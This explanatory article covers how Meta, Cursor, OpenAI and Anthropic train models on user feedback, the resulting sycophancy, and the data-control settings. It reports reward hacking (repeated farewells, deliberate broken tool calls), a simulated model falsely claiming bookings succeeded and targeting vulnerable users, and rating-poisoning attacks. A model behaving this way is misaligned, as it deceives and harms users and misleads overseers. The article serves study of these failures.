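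Given a hearted and an unhearted reply from a set of 5,000 later conversations, P[Love] would score the hearted one higher about 85 per cent of the time. The researchers also used it to score ten versions of Meta's chatbot on their replies to the same 10,000 prompts, and compared each version's average score with the change in hearts when real users tried it. The correlation was 0.95, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship. They therefore recommend P[Love] as a check before release, alongside tests of helpfulness, accuracy and safety.

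That figure calls for caution because nobody had trained the ten versions directly to earn hearts, and a score that predicts well can stop doing so once a model is trained against it. P[Love] was also poor at telling true replies from false ones. The replies it scored highest were often farewells, including "Take care of yourself and know you're loved."

### What happened when Meta trained for hearts

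Meta combined P[Love] with two other reward models, one for helpfulness and one for safety, both trained on annotators' comparisons. Each of the three reward models had its own set of prompts. For every prompt, the chatbot wrote four replies and the researchers trained it on the best-scoring one, with a KL penalty to limit drift from the original model. They made three versions that differed only in the weight given to hearts, and randomly assigned each user to one. Each version answered at least a million prompts.

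| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on helpfulness | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Weight on safety | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Weight on hearts | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Hearts per million prompts | 1,000 | 1,097 | 1,280 |
| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Unsafe replies on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

Hearts rose by 9.7 per cent in the moderate version and 28 per cent in the aggressive one. The larger rise amounts to 280 more hearts per million prompts, and 998,720 replies still got none. The researchers put the true gain per million prompts between 187 and 374 hearts for the aggressive version and between 7 and 187 for the moderate one. These ranges are probably too narrow, because the calculation treats every prompt as independent, while a few users can leave many hearts each. The aggressive version's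 gain is too large to be easily explained by this, but the moderate version's might not be distinguishable from zero under a stricter test.

The average P[Love] score rose by about 18 and 33 per cent, somewhat more than hearts did. The score still ranked the versions correctly after Meta had used it as a training target, and the differences are within the margin of error.

Han and colleagues report that helpfulness fell by 4 and 16 per cent, though the gap between reward model scores is more informative than a percentage. The aggressive version scored 0.25 points below the baseline. If that gap were the same for every prompt, the Bradley-Terry formula would give about a 56 per cent chance that an annotator prefers the baseline's reply, which is a noticeable but not drastic decline. The researchers attribute the falls to the limited amount of training, since training for hearts leaves less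 for helpfulness. They also found that hearts and safety tended to conflict.

Users mostly gained a change of tone. Replies became more cheerful and had more exclamation marks, but stayed nearly the same length. Hearts increased most in role-playing, relationship support and casual companionship. Both heart-trained versions asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

Training made the chatbot say goodbye more often, even without a pleasant chat beforehand. In the original data, messages containing the word "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive a heart, because people often react at the end of a pleasant chat. In one example, a user greeted the chatbot, and it replied that it had been nice chatting and wished them a wonderful day. When another user typed gibberish, the aggressive version said goodbye turn after turn. This is reward hacking, which means raising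 a score without improving what it was meant to measure. The researchers saw no such repetition in the moderate version, although its goodbyes had nearly tripled. They suggest counting a high heart score only when the helpfulness score is also high, which would allow a farewell at the end of a conversation and penalise one at the start.

Han and colleagues call hearts implicit feedback. A heart is explicit by the usual distinction, because pressing it is deliberate, but the person may have meant it as thanks or a farewell and not as an instruction to make the chatbot more affectionate with everyone. Meta's internal review board judged that the study posed minimal risk. The researchers analysed de-identified conversations under the platform's terms of service, which also covered people who never pressed a heart.

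### Fifteen versions of a character chatbot

The CharacterFlywheel project used reactions more cautiously and on a larger scale. Meta built seven versions of its character model before the public launch in July 2024 and eight more by April 2025. The stated aim was to increase engagement, measured by breadth and depth. Breadth is the average share of periods during a test in which each person used the product, and depth is the average amount of use among people who used it at all. One can rise while the other falls. If 40 people send 2,000 messages, depth is 50 messages each. If ten newcomers then send five messages each, total use rises but depth falls to 41.

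Each new version went through the same loop.

1. Meta released a model and logged millions of conversations with it.
2. Software filtered the traffic for privacy and safety, removed near-duplicates and picked a varied sample. At least 10 per cent had to be opening exchanges, and no single character could supply more than 3 per cent.
3. Annotators read complete conversations from this traffic and from internal tests. They ranked alternative replies by how engaging they were, answered questions about quality and rewrote poor replies.
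4. The team trained reward models on the rankings and, separately, on users' behaviour.
5. Candidate models wrote new replies to users' prompts. The best-scoring reply to each became an example to imitate if it passed a threshold. Further training, including reinforcement learning, followed.
6. The new model went to a random group of users, typically 10 per cent of traffic, for a week. If it did well, it replaced the old one and the loop began again.

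A company that uses this loop has to keep collecting its users' conversations, because recent ones are more useful for training. Nie and colleagues trained one model on prompts from the latest version's traffic and another on prompts from older versions. The newer prompts produced 10.6 per cent more depth and 1.6 per cent more breadth. Annotators' rankings also became outdated quickly. A reward model trained on data up to September 2024 predicted 72.5 per cent of choices in that month's batch of existing conversations, but only 57.5 per cent in December's.

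Seven of the eight versions released after the launch raised engagement. The largest gains, from different versions, were 8.8 per cent in breadth and 19.4 per cent in depth. Feedback wasn't the only cause. Letting the characters send pictures on request added 1.7 per cent to breadth, and Nie and colleagues say that model updates don't fully explain the product's overall growth. The characters also got better at following the descriptions their creators had written, with violations falling from 26.6 per cent in version 2 to 5.8 per cent in version 8. None of these figures measures whether people were better off for talking to the characters more.

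#### Five signals tried, two kept

The team trained models to predict five things a user might do after a reply: continue the conversation within ten minutes, react with a heart, react with a thumbs-up, react with a thumbs-down, or write a comment. It kept only the models for continuing and thumbs-up, and used them only to help choose which replies to imitate in step 5. It dropped the model for hearts, which Meta's other team had selected as its main signal.

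Nie and colleagues concluded that none of these predictors was safe to use as a direct target for reinforcement learning. Users tend to ignore a clarifying question and reward the answer that follows, so a model that predicts thumbs-up scores long answers above clarifying questions. Users also tend to give thumbs-up at the end of conversations, where thanks and compliments are common, a pattern the researchers link to the sycophancy that OpenAI found in ChatGPT. The ratio of positive to negative reactions differs between topics such as romantic role-play and image requests, so a model can score well by recognising the topic. A user who was already happy three messages earlier may also reward a mediocre reply.

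Continuing a conversation is also an ambiguous signal, because people write back when an answer is wrong too. Rewarding it also conflicts with rewarding hearts, because it discourages the goodbyes that a model trained for hearts learns to say.

Annotators' preferences therefore remained the main reward. Nie and colleagues found behavioural data noisy even after heavy filtering, but they could control the quality and mix of annotators' comparisons. Users contributed most through their conversations, which supplied situations for annotators to judge and for the model to practise on. The choice of conversations can also introduce bias. When the team picked the prompts whose replies had the lowest average reward, it got four times too many role-play and romantic chats, because longer conversations scored lower whatever their quality. It then switched to prompts whose replies varied widely in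 score.

#### The failure of version 12

Annotators' judgements didn't prevent over-optimisation either. For each version, the team measured how often a reward model preferred the new version's replies to the previous version's, so 50 per cent meant no change. Successful versions usually scored between 50 and 65 per cent. Version 12 scored 70.7 per cent on user traffic but only 43.7 per cent on internal traffic, where it did worse than the previous version.

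With real users, breadth rose by only 0.05 per cent and depth fell by 2.9 per cent. Nie and colleagues explain that the training had pushed the model towards replies unlike those the reward model had learned from, where its scores were unreliable. Emoji use had also spiked in versions 11 and 12. The team now treats a very high score, or a wide gap between the two kinds of traffic, as a warning. Later versions stayed below 65 per cent, with 60 as the ideal, and engagement recovered. The limit is based on a small number of releases, so it may not apply to other products.

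### Coding assistants

Programmers react to an AI model's suggestions as they work. When Cursor's Tab feature suggests the next edit, the user presses a key to accept it or keeps typing. Tab handles more than 400 million requests a day, and *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, by Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, explains how the company trains on these responses. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* discussed the system in October 2025.

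A suggestion that nobody wants interrupts the user, so the model has to learn when to stay silent. In a simplified version of Cursor's reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25 and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, the average reward for making a suggestion is

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25.

If the suggestion has a 40 per cent chance of acceptance, its expected reward is 0.15 and the model should show it, but at 10 per cent the expected reward is −0.15 and the model should show nothing. The break-even point is 25 per cent, and Cursor can move it by changing the rewards. The real formula also accounts for a suggestion's size and for further edits elsewhere in the code.

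The training method requires reactions to the current model, because reactions to an older one are to suggestions the new one might not make. Cursor therefore releases an updated model, collects reactions and trains again. Each round of release and collection takes one and a half to two hours. The resulting model made 21 per cent fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28 per cent higher rate. If the amount of work stayed the same, users accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), and the improvement was almost entirely a reduction in unwanted ones.

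Cursor later extended the idea to Composer, a model that carries out longer programming tasks. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes its main training as further pre-training followed by large-scale reinforcement learning. Much of this kind of reinforcement learning takes place in simulated coding environments, but users are harder to simulate than computers. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues (March 2026), describes how Cursor also trains the model on interactions with real users. The company gathers billions of tokens of these interactions, converts users' responses into rewards, updates the model, tests it and releases it. The cycle takes about five hours.

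In a controlled comparison of Composer 1.5, edits were 2.28 per cent more likely to remain in the user's code, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13 per cent and responses came 10.3 per cent sooner. Whether an edit remains is a better measure than whether the user accepted it, because people accept code and then delete it. This measure is also less visible to users, who have no reason to think of leaving a line alone as feedback.

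Composer also learned to exploit its reward. Cursor at first discarded any example in which the model made an invalid call to a tool, such as a command to read a file. A broken call on a difficult task therefore avoided the penalty for failing, and training made deliberate broken calls more common until Cursor began to count them as failures. Part of the reward also depended on the model's edits. Asking a question avoided the risk of being penalised for a bad edit, so Composer began to ask questions instead of attempting difficult edits. Meta's thumbs-up models, by contrast, undervalued clarifying questions. In both cases the reward covered only part of what a good assistant does, and training favoured the behaviour it covered.

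Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to get away with in real use, because people trying to finish their work will object, whereas in a simulation it just raises the model's score. They add that if the reward captures what users want, a higher reward means a better model by definition. The difficulty is designing a reward that does so. Cursor noticed the excess of questions through its own monitoring, but with such a fast cycle, the effects of a flawed reward can also reach users within hours. Longer tasks will slow the cycle. Composer usually gets a reaction within an hour, but an agent that works alone for half a day will get fewer reactions, each to a finished piece of work.

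### What developers disclose about user data

Meta and Cursor published these accounts voluntarily, but the documents that accompany a new model usually contain much less detail. In December 2025, Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* (2025) criticized OpenAI and Google for describing their training data only very briefly in their model cards. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published in September, gives no more detail. It refers to "diverse datasets", filtered to reduce personal information, and does not mention users in its account of the training data. It does disclose that OpenAI builds some of its safety tests from difficult examples in users' conversations, including tests about self-harm and eating disorders for users under 18.

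The system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 is similar. Anthropic lists public information from the internet, public and private datasets, and synthetic data from other models, and discusses paid workers in a separate passage, but does not list user conversations separately.

The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that providers of general-purpose models must disclose on a form whether they trained on data from users' interactions with any of their products. They must also name the products and the kinds of data, such as text or images.

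On this form, OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) answers no to training on interactions with the model and yes to training on interactions with other products. It names ChatGPT and Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, and lists text, images, video and audio, subject to users' settings and opt-outs. The "no" offers limited reassurance because OpenAI completed the form the day before the model went on sale in Europe, when ordinary users had had little chance to talk to it, and the same form covers the model's later releases.

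According to Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, chats and coding sessions may enter training if the user has allowed it, or if the user reports a bug or gives feedback, for instance with the thumbs buttons. Anthropic thus treats a rating as a route into training separate from that permission. The company may also use data from employees' work with models it hasn't released.

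These forms establish that users' data goes into current models, which the system cards leave unclear. They don't include how many conversations each company used or how it used them. AIAL's *GPAI Training Transparency*, a project that grades the forms, gave the GPT-6 Astra summary a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness, and the Claude Opus 5 summary a C and a D+. It had found 80 summaries and listed another 46 models that appeared to need one but for which it could find none. ChatGPT and Claude users can therefore learn that their reactions may be training data, but not how much weight a reaction carried or what it did to the model, which Meta's researchers could say about hearts.

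## What goes wrong when a model learns to please its users?

A thumbs-up shows that an answer pleased a user when they read it. Developers want answers that are true and good for the user, and these usually please users too. But training reinforces whatever earns high ratings, including flattery. Researchers call a model sycophantic when it tells users what they want to hear at the expense of the truth or the users' interests.

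### Where approval and interest part

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) lists several reasons why ratings mislead. People like answers that support their own views. They also rate answers before seeing the effects, so someone who is encouraged by a chatbot to quit their job immediately may press thumbs-up that evening and regret quitting a month later. And they can't see everything an assistant does, such as a failed attempt to book a flight.

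In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) asked 800 participants to discuss a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. Some talked to a version that endorsed their actions and others to a version that didn't. On seven-point scales, those who had talked to the endorsing version rated themselves 1.04 points more in the right and were 0.49 points less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also rated its answers 9 per cent higher in quality, trusted it more and were more inclined to use it again. A company that trained on users' ratings of quality, trust or willingness to return would therefore have rewarded the version that left people less willing to repair the relationship.

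The researchers measured people's intentions right after the chat rather than their later behavior, and deliberately chose low-stakes conflicts. But by the time Cheng and colleagues published the work in Science in 2026, it had grown to three experiments with 2,405 participants, and a single conversation was enough to produce the effect.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, on 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* cites a Bloomberg report in which someone posing as a person with an eating disorder asked ChatGPT for affirmations celebrating hunger, and it wrote them.

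By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began to roll the model back fully to the earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published within days, blamed the problem on too much focus on short-term feedback. A longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2 May 2025), said the update combined several changes, involving user feedback, memory and fresher data, each of which had looked beneficial when tested separately. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI trains its models on a mixture of rewards, and it believes the changes together weakened the primary reward, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

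OpenAI didn't publish the weights, but invented numbers show how this can happen. Suppose a user asks about a poor business plan. The primary reward gives honest criticism 1.0 and warm praise 0.6, while the thumbs reward gives criticism 0.3 and praise 0.8. If the thumbs reward makes up a share w of the total, criticism leads by

0.4(1 − w) − 0.5w = 0.4 − 0.9w.

At a share of 10 per cent, criticism scores much higher overall than praise. Praise scores higher once the share passes about 44 per cent, although the two answers' scores on each reward have not changed.

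The tests before release didn't reveal the problem. OpenAI's offline tests, which run a model on prepared questions, generally looked good. In an A/B test, which gives a new version to a small group of users and compares their responses with other users', people seemed to like the update. But OpenAI judges A/B tests by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side choices and usage, so it was measuring user approval of a model partly trained to win approval. Some expert testers said the model felt "slightly off", but their concerns were about tone and style, and nobody in the hands-on testing explicitly flagged sycophancy. Staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, yet no release test measured it. OpenAI weighed the testers' unease against the good test results and launched the update, which it later called the wrong decision.

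OpenAI then changed its release rules so that problems with personality, reliability or deception can block a launch even when the A/B results are good. It also promised to test for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing, offer an optional early trial of some updates, and announce even small changes. Its first account had promised to give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction. That should help with advice people come to regret, but perhaps not with flattery, since Cheng's participants were more willing to return to the chatbot that flattered them.

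OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment, and it published no experiment that removed only the reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. So the episode is good evidence that the release process failed, but weaker evidence about how much of the flattery came from the ratings.

### A model that singles out the easily influenced

Before this update, Williams and colleagues had studied a more serious possibility in simulation, using language models to play the users and rate the answers. They started from a small Meta model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which already had safety training. In each round, they had it talk to the simulated users, then trained it on the conversations with especially good or bad ratings.

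Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. In one setting, the model tried to book tickets with a tool that returned an error. Users gave poor ratings when it admitted this, so it learned to say the booking had succeeded. In another, it learned to agree with political opinions, however extreme.

The most troubling result came from conversations resembling therapy, in which 98 per cent of the simulated users rewarded sound advice and 2 per cent rewarded encouragement of harmful habits such as drug use. The model learned to recognise the 2 per cent from their background descriptions and encourage their harmful habits, while still giving everyone else sound advice.

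Averaging rewards over many users does little to stop a model from learning to give harmful answers to the few users who reward them. Suppose 2% of users are vulnerable, and a harmful answer gains one point from each of them but loses one point with anyone else. Giving that answer to everyone would change the average reward by 0.02 − 0.98 = −0.96, so training would discourage it, but giving it only to the vulnerable users would raise the average by 0.02, so training would encourage it.

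The researchers tried two main remedies. They mixed in safety data, up to three quarters of the training set, which reduced the harmful behaviour only a little. They also had another model, GPT-4o-mini, remove harmful conversations before training. This filter often helped, but in the booking setting the model stopped lying and began to talk users out of their trips instead. Scores on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often didn't change after the harmful training. They improved when safety data was added, although the therapy conversations were still harmful.

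The simulated users rewarded bad advice because the researchers designed them to. The study therefore shows what training may do if such people exist and the model can recognise them, but not how common they are. Williams and colleagues argue that paid raters are harder to exploit in this way, because a model usually has no information about the person who will judge its answer. A chatbot's user, by contrast, may have described their worries earlier in the conversation.

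### Sycophancy in newer models

People are often right, so counting how often a model agrees with them isn't enough to measure sycophancy. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) at Meta therefore counted only agreement with claims that called for correction or doubt. They wrote 3,298 messages from invented users and sent them to 14 models, including Claude 4.6 Opus, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The models' rates of inappropriate agreement ranged from 0.18 to 47.88 per cent. This spread suggests that sycophancy in chatbots is avoidable, though the models tested are older than GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.

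On average, models agreed inappropriately with 34.2 per cent of messages that signalled little openness to disagreement and 14 per cent of messages that signalled a lot. Adding a paragraph about the user just before the message raised the rate of inappropriate agreement in all 14 models, by an average of 7 percentage points. The increase was 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus and 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. Chatbots with memory routinely give the model this kind of information, and OpenAI reported that memory had made sycophancy worse in some cases.

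Personal advice is harder to score. Cheng and colleagues took 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had ruled against all of these posters, but 11 models told them they weren't at fault in 51 per cent of cases on average. The forum can be wrong, but such frequent disagreement in the user's favour is hard to explain as independent judgement.

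OpenAI first responded to its model's flattery in April 2025 by changing the model's instructions. In *SWAY*, Bhalla and Gligorić (2026) tested six models and found that telling them not to be sycophantic helped moderately and could backfire. Having a model consider what it would answer if the user had suggested the opposite brought sycophancy close to zero, and the model still responded to real evidence.

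### Ratings meant to mislead

Some people may rate dishonestly. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) showed that one ordinary user could, with a fairly small number of ratings, make a model more likely to give everyone false information or insecure code, even when those ratings were mixed with many honest ones. They worked with small open models, and commercial systems may have safeguards that outsiders can't examine.

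Honest ratings on other subjects did little to cancel the false ones, so a developer can't rely on the volume of honest ratings alone. Capping how much each account contributes, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT, is a more direct defence, but it depends on how well the company can tell when several accounts belong to one person. Filters can remove suspicious or harmful examples, but Williams and colleagues found that a model may learn whatever the filter lets through.

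When training uses several rewards, an answer that wins only on user approval may still lose overall. This protects users only while the other rewards carry enough weight, and OpenAI believes they didn't in April 2025. Developers can also keep a set of tests out of training and run them before every release. Those tests have to look for the particular fault, since OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, and standard tests in the simulations missed behaviour aimed at only a few users. Williams and colleagues recommend inspecting conversations like those the model trained on, where such behaviour is more likely to show.

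### What users notice

Ignoring users would also have drawbacks, because they notice failures that nobody thought to test for, as Meta's Hindi-speaking users did when they got replies in English. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026), the researchers planted errors in good answers and asked two models to improve the answers, with or without a simulated user's comment. The larger model fixed 95.6 per cent of the errors with the comment and 86.3 per cent without it. The smaller model fixed 77.9 per cent with the comment and 42.7 per cent without it.

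The pattern was similar for 1,000 comments from real conversations. The larger model dealt with the complaint in 89 per cent of cases with the comment and 70 per cent without it, and the smaller model in 53 per cent with it and 26 per cent without. These figures are less certain because an AI judge decided whether the models had dealt with each complaint, and on real conversations it agreed only weakly with a human checker (a kappa of 0.24, against 0.81 for the planted errors).

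AI judges also had trouble recognising the benefit. Don-Yehiya and colleagues selected the real cases in which the larger model had solved the problem only with the user's comment. A stronger model then compared the two revisions and preferred the successful one in only 34 per cent of these cases. A developer that replaced users with AI judges could therefore lose some of the corrections it most needs.

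A thumbs-down is less informative than a comment, because it doesn't show whether the answer was wrong, slow or unwelcome. Comments still need sorting, because in an automated check only 48 per cent of them applied to everyone who might ask the same question. For example, someone who asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan is stating a preference rather than correcting a mistake.

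A user who is refused an answer to an innocent question about medicines has good reason to press thumbs-down, and that rating could help a developer find a needless refusal. But, as with hearts, ratings also count against refusals that were right. The ratings are useful if they lead somebody to read the conversations, but a reward built directly from them would discourage right and needless refusals alike.

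### Is the feedback to blame, or the weight it gets?

Models show some sycophancy before anyone rates their answers. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) followed five families of small open models through 13 stages of training. They placed a wrong claim before multiple-choice questions and measured how much it shifted each model's answer. Every model that had only been pre-trained deferred to such claims, and deferred more when they were attributed to a professor than to an unreliable source.

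Backing down in conversation had a different origin. When a user objected to a correct answer without giving a reason, pre-trained models mostly kept their answer, while every post-trained model abandoned it more often. This included two models that had been trained to imitate good answers but not yet on preferences. Ratings therefore can't be the whole explanation, although AI-written examples may pass on habits from models that were trained on ratings.

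Paid raters favour agreement as well. Bhattacharjee and colleagues examined three sets of human preferences and measured how much more often people preferred the more agreeable of two answers than the less agreeable one. Among crowdworkers rating for Anthropic, the difference was 10.6 percentage points. It was 8.6 points on Chatbot Arena, a site where members of the public compare models, and 1.5 points in a dataset designed to capture diverse values across five countries. Much of this preference was for answers that agreed with people who were right.

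For false claims about morality or personal relationships, however, the public on Chatbot Arena favoured the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points and the crowdworkers by only 3.4, while the annotators in the five-country dataset slightly favoured the less agreeable one. The three groups saw different questions and answers, so these results don't cleanly compare users with paid raters. But they fit a conjecture in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) that ratings are most biased when the person who wrote the question also judges the answer, because a rater who holds a mistaken belief will prefer an answer that confirms it.

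Shapira and colleagues also show how training enlarges a bias. The exact solution for RLHF, in which a smaller β means a weaker penalty for changing the model, indicates the size of the effect. Suppose a model endorses a user's false belief 20 per cent of the time, and endorsements score 0.5 higher than corrections. Training raises the rate to 29 per cent with β at 1, and to 65 per cent with β at 0.25. If corrections score 0.5 higher instead, training with β at 0.25 cuts the rate to about 3 per cent. Training with a weak penalty can therefore make a model more honest or more sycophantic, depending on which answers the reward favours.

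The researchers tested whether publicly available reward models favour agreeing with a user's mistake or correcting it. For each of many questions containing a mistake, they generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers and scored them with the reward models. The agreeing answers scored higher on average for 30 to 40 per cent of the questions. When the researchers then generated several answers and kept the one with the highest score, sycophancy rose on those questions and fell on the rest. They propose subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever a model endorses a false belief, just large enough to stop training from increasing sycophancy. The penalty requires a reliable way to detect agreement, and they haven't yet tested their version in training.

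AI judges can introduce the same bias. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had a model write grading rules for values such as supportiveness, and some of the rules rewarded validating the user's views. They then tested 20 values chosen because they seemed likely to cause this. Across these values, a small model's rate of inappropriate agreement was 39.9 per cent after training with rules that emphasised the value, and 36.9 per cent after training with rules that emphasised its opposite.

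Meta's experiment with hearts provides the most direct evidence about weight, because the three versions differed in little else. The higher weight did more damage, and even the lower weight produced more goodbyes, but Han and colleagues found that adjusting the weights was an effective way to limit the problem. Mixing safety data with the user feedback worked less well in the simulated therapy conversations, where the model still learned to encourage the users who rewarded it.

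## What do the data-control settings switch off?

A company's rules determine which conversations it can use for training, and users' main control over this is a switch in their account settings. In ChatGPT, OpenAI labels this switch "Improve the model for everyone". Turning it off keeps most new chats out of training but does not delete any data, and a single thumbs-up afterwards can still allow OpenAI to train on the whole conversation.

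What may happen to a chat depends on the type of account, the training setting, whether the chat was temporary, whether the user rated an answer, whether safety software flagged it and whether the user deleted it. For a personal Claude account, Anthropic's rules on training come to roughly this:

may be used = (setting on AND not incognito) OR rated OR flagged

Incognito is Anthropic's name for a temporary chat. Because the policy joins its conditions with "OR", a rating or a flag is enough by itself to permit training on a chat, whatever the user chose in the settings. Retention follows different rules, so a company can keep a chat on its servers for years even if no developer may train on it.

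### Business and personal accounts

According to OpenAI's *Data controls in ChatGPT*, training is on by default for Free, Plus and Pro plans. It is off by default for Business, Enterprise, Edu and Healthcare workspaces, and for customers of the API, which lets other companies' software use OpenAI's models. Businesses can opt in, and OpenAI offers eligible API customers free daily tokens on the traffic they share.

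Anthropic doesn't train on its commercial customers' data by default either. But the commercial version of *Is my data used for model training?* makes an exception for customers who report a bug or press the thumbs-up or thumbs-down button. Under that exception, a lawyer whose firm pays for Claude could make a client's contract available for training by rating Claude's summary of it.

A business can also negotiate over retention. Under zero data retention, the provider keeps no copy of a customer's requests or the model's answers. In June 2026 Anthropic began keeping all inputs and outputs of its most capable models for 30 days, even for customers with zero-retention agreements, as its *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models* describes. It did so because some attacks can be detected only by looking across many requests. An attacker may send hundreds of slight variations of one forbidden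 question, each of which looks unremarkable alone.

Business customers with strict rules on who may see their data needed another arrangement. Anthropic announced one in September, developed it further with more than 100 customers and opened a public beta in November, according to Anthropic's *Zero data retention with Enterprise Frontier Safeguards is now in beta* (2026). Customers can keep the logs in their own computing environment, under their own encryption keys, while Anthropic runs the software that checks for misuse. Personal accounts have no equivalent, and the June change did not affect them because Anthropic already kept their chats for safety purposes.

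### What the training switch covers

OpenAI promises not to train on new conversations once a user opts out, but it makes no such promise about earlier ones. It is less clear whether the promise covers new messages that a user adds to an old conversation after opting out.

The switch also has several limits. For a signed-in user it applies on the web and on mobile devices, but someone who isn't signed in has to set it in each browser. Voice mode and Codex have their own controls. Opting out covers ordinary Codex tasks, but a separate setting called "Include environments" determines whether OpenAI may also train on further material from Codex's workspace. A programmer who turns off only the ChatGPT setting could therefore still be sharing this material.

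Anthropic promises in *How long do you store my data?* that once a user turns its training setting off, it will not use their previous or new chats for future training. It makes an exception for training runs already in progress, and turning the setting off does not affect models that have finished training. Tom's Guide, which compared six chatbots in July 2026, described Anthropic's setting as covering future conversations, like OpenAI's. Anthropic's own wording is broader and is the better guide to what the company has promised.

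Turning on Claude's setting can also allow training on old messages. The permission applies to new and resumed chats, and Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* says training data may include the entire related conversation. If someone allows training today and adds one question to a chat from last year, the whole chat apparently becomes eligible.

Refusing training changes retention at Anthropic more than at OpenAI. OpenAI keeps saved ChatGPT chats whether or not the user allows training. If the user allows training, Anthropic may keep chats in its training systems for up to five years, in de-identified form. Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025), which announced this period, said that people who refused would keep the existing 30-day period. According to the company's retention page, the 30 days start when a user deletes a conversation, so chats that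 a user never deletes stay on Anthropic's servers even if that user refuses training.

OpenAI says authorised staff and contractors may look at ChatGPT conversations for four purposes: investigating abuse or a security incident, giving support, handling legal matters and improving models. Opting out stops them from looking at conversations to improve models, but not for the other three purposes.

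### Temporary chats

A temporary chat lets a user keep one conversation out of training without changing the main setting. OpenAI doesn't train on it and leaves it out of the user's history, but may keep a copy for up to 30 days for safety purposes. If the user saves the chat, it becomes a regular chat, and OpenAI may then train on it if the user's training setting is on.

Temporary chats aren't necessarily anonymous. According to OpenAI's *Temporary chat in ChatGPT*, users can choose a personalised version that draws on memories from earlier conversations but adds no new ones. Some custom versions of ChatGPT also send data to outside companies, which apply their own privacy policies and may keep the data for longer than 30 days.

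Anthropic likewise doesn't use Claude's incognito chats to improve Claude, even if the user has allowed training on everything else. If someone rates an answer in such a chat, one rule keeps the conversation out of training while another lets the company use whatever the user has rated, and neither company's guidance makes clear which applies. Users can avoid this uncertainty by not rating answers in these chats.

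### Ratings after a refusal

If a ChatGPT user who has opted out of training gives a response a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, OpenAI may still train on the entire conversation. For example, if someone spends forty messages on a tax dispute, then asks for a joke and gives it a thumbs-up, OpenAI may train on the names and amounts in the earlier messages.

OpenAI has a technical reason for collecting the conversation along with the rating, since training a reward model requires both. Some people who refuse general training may also want to report a particular mistake. But a person could easily think the rating button only records a quick reaction, especially after choosing a setting that seems to rule out training.

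Users may also miss the exception because OpenAI doesn't state it everywhere. The help-centre article *How your data is used to improve model performance* includes it, but a page with the same title on OpenAI's main website, dated 13 March 2026, describes the opt-out without mentioning ratings.

Anthropic has a similar rule. When a user rates a response, Anthropic keeps the whole conversation for up to five years, along with any custom writing style or preferences. It removes the link to the user's account before using the feedback and doesn't combine it with the user's other chats. It excludes raw content from connected services such as Google Drive, unless the user copied that content into the conversation. The five-year period also applies to chats that users allow Anthropic to train on, so after a single thumbs-down, a chat can be kept about as long as if the user had never opted out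 of training.

### Safety flags

Anthropic's other exception needs no action from the user. If the company's software flags a conversation for safety review, Anthropic may use the chat to detect violations of its rules and to train models for its Safeguards team, which enforces them. Anthropic's *I would like to input sensitive data into my chats with Claude* adds safety research to the permitted uses. The main purpose is to improve the classifiers that recognise harmful requests. This is narrower than teaching Claude to write better answers, but it is still training, and the user may have refused to allow that.

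Anthropic's *Updates to our Privacy Policy*, a summary of its July 2026 policy changes, says users can control whether their conversations improve its models. They can do this through the main setting, but they can't control whether a conversation is flagged. Tom's Guide points out that the policy doesn't define exactly what triggers a flag or commit Anthropic to telling the user about one. A novelist who asks how a poison works could trigger a flag by accident and never find out.

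Anthropic may also keep flagged messages longer, for up to two years, and the scores from its safety software for up to seven years.

OpenAI's Trusted Access programmes, such as Daybreak Blue, support sensitive security work. During Daybreak sessions on a personal account, OpenAI may train on the content even when the main switch is off, to strengthen its protection against cyber misuse. The user's ordinary setting applies again outside those sessions. OpenAI's consumer guidance has no broader rule that lets it train on flagged chats in general.

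### Deletion

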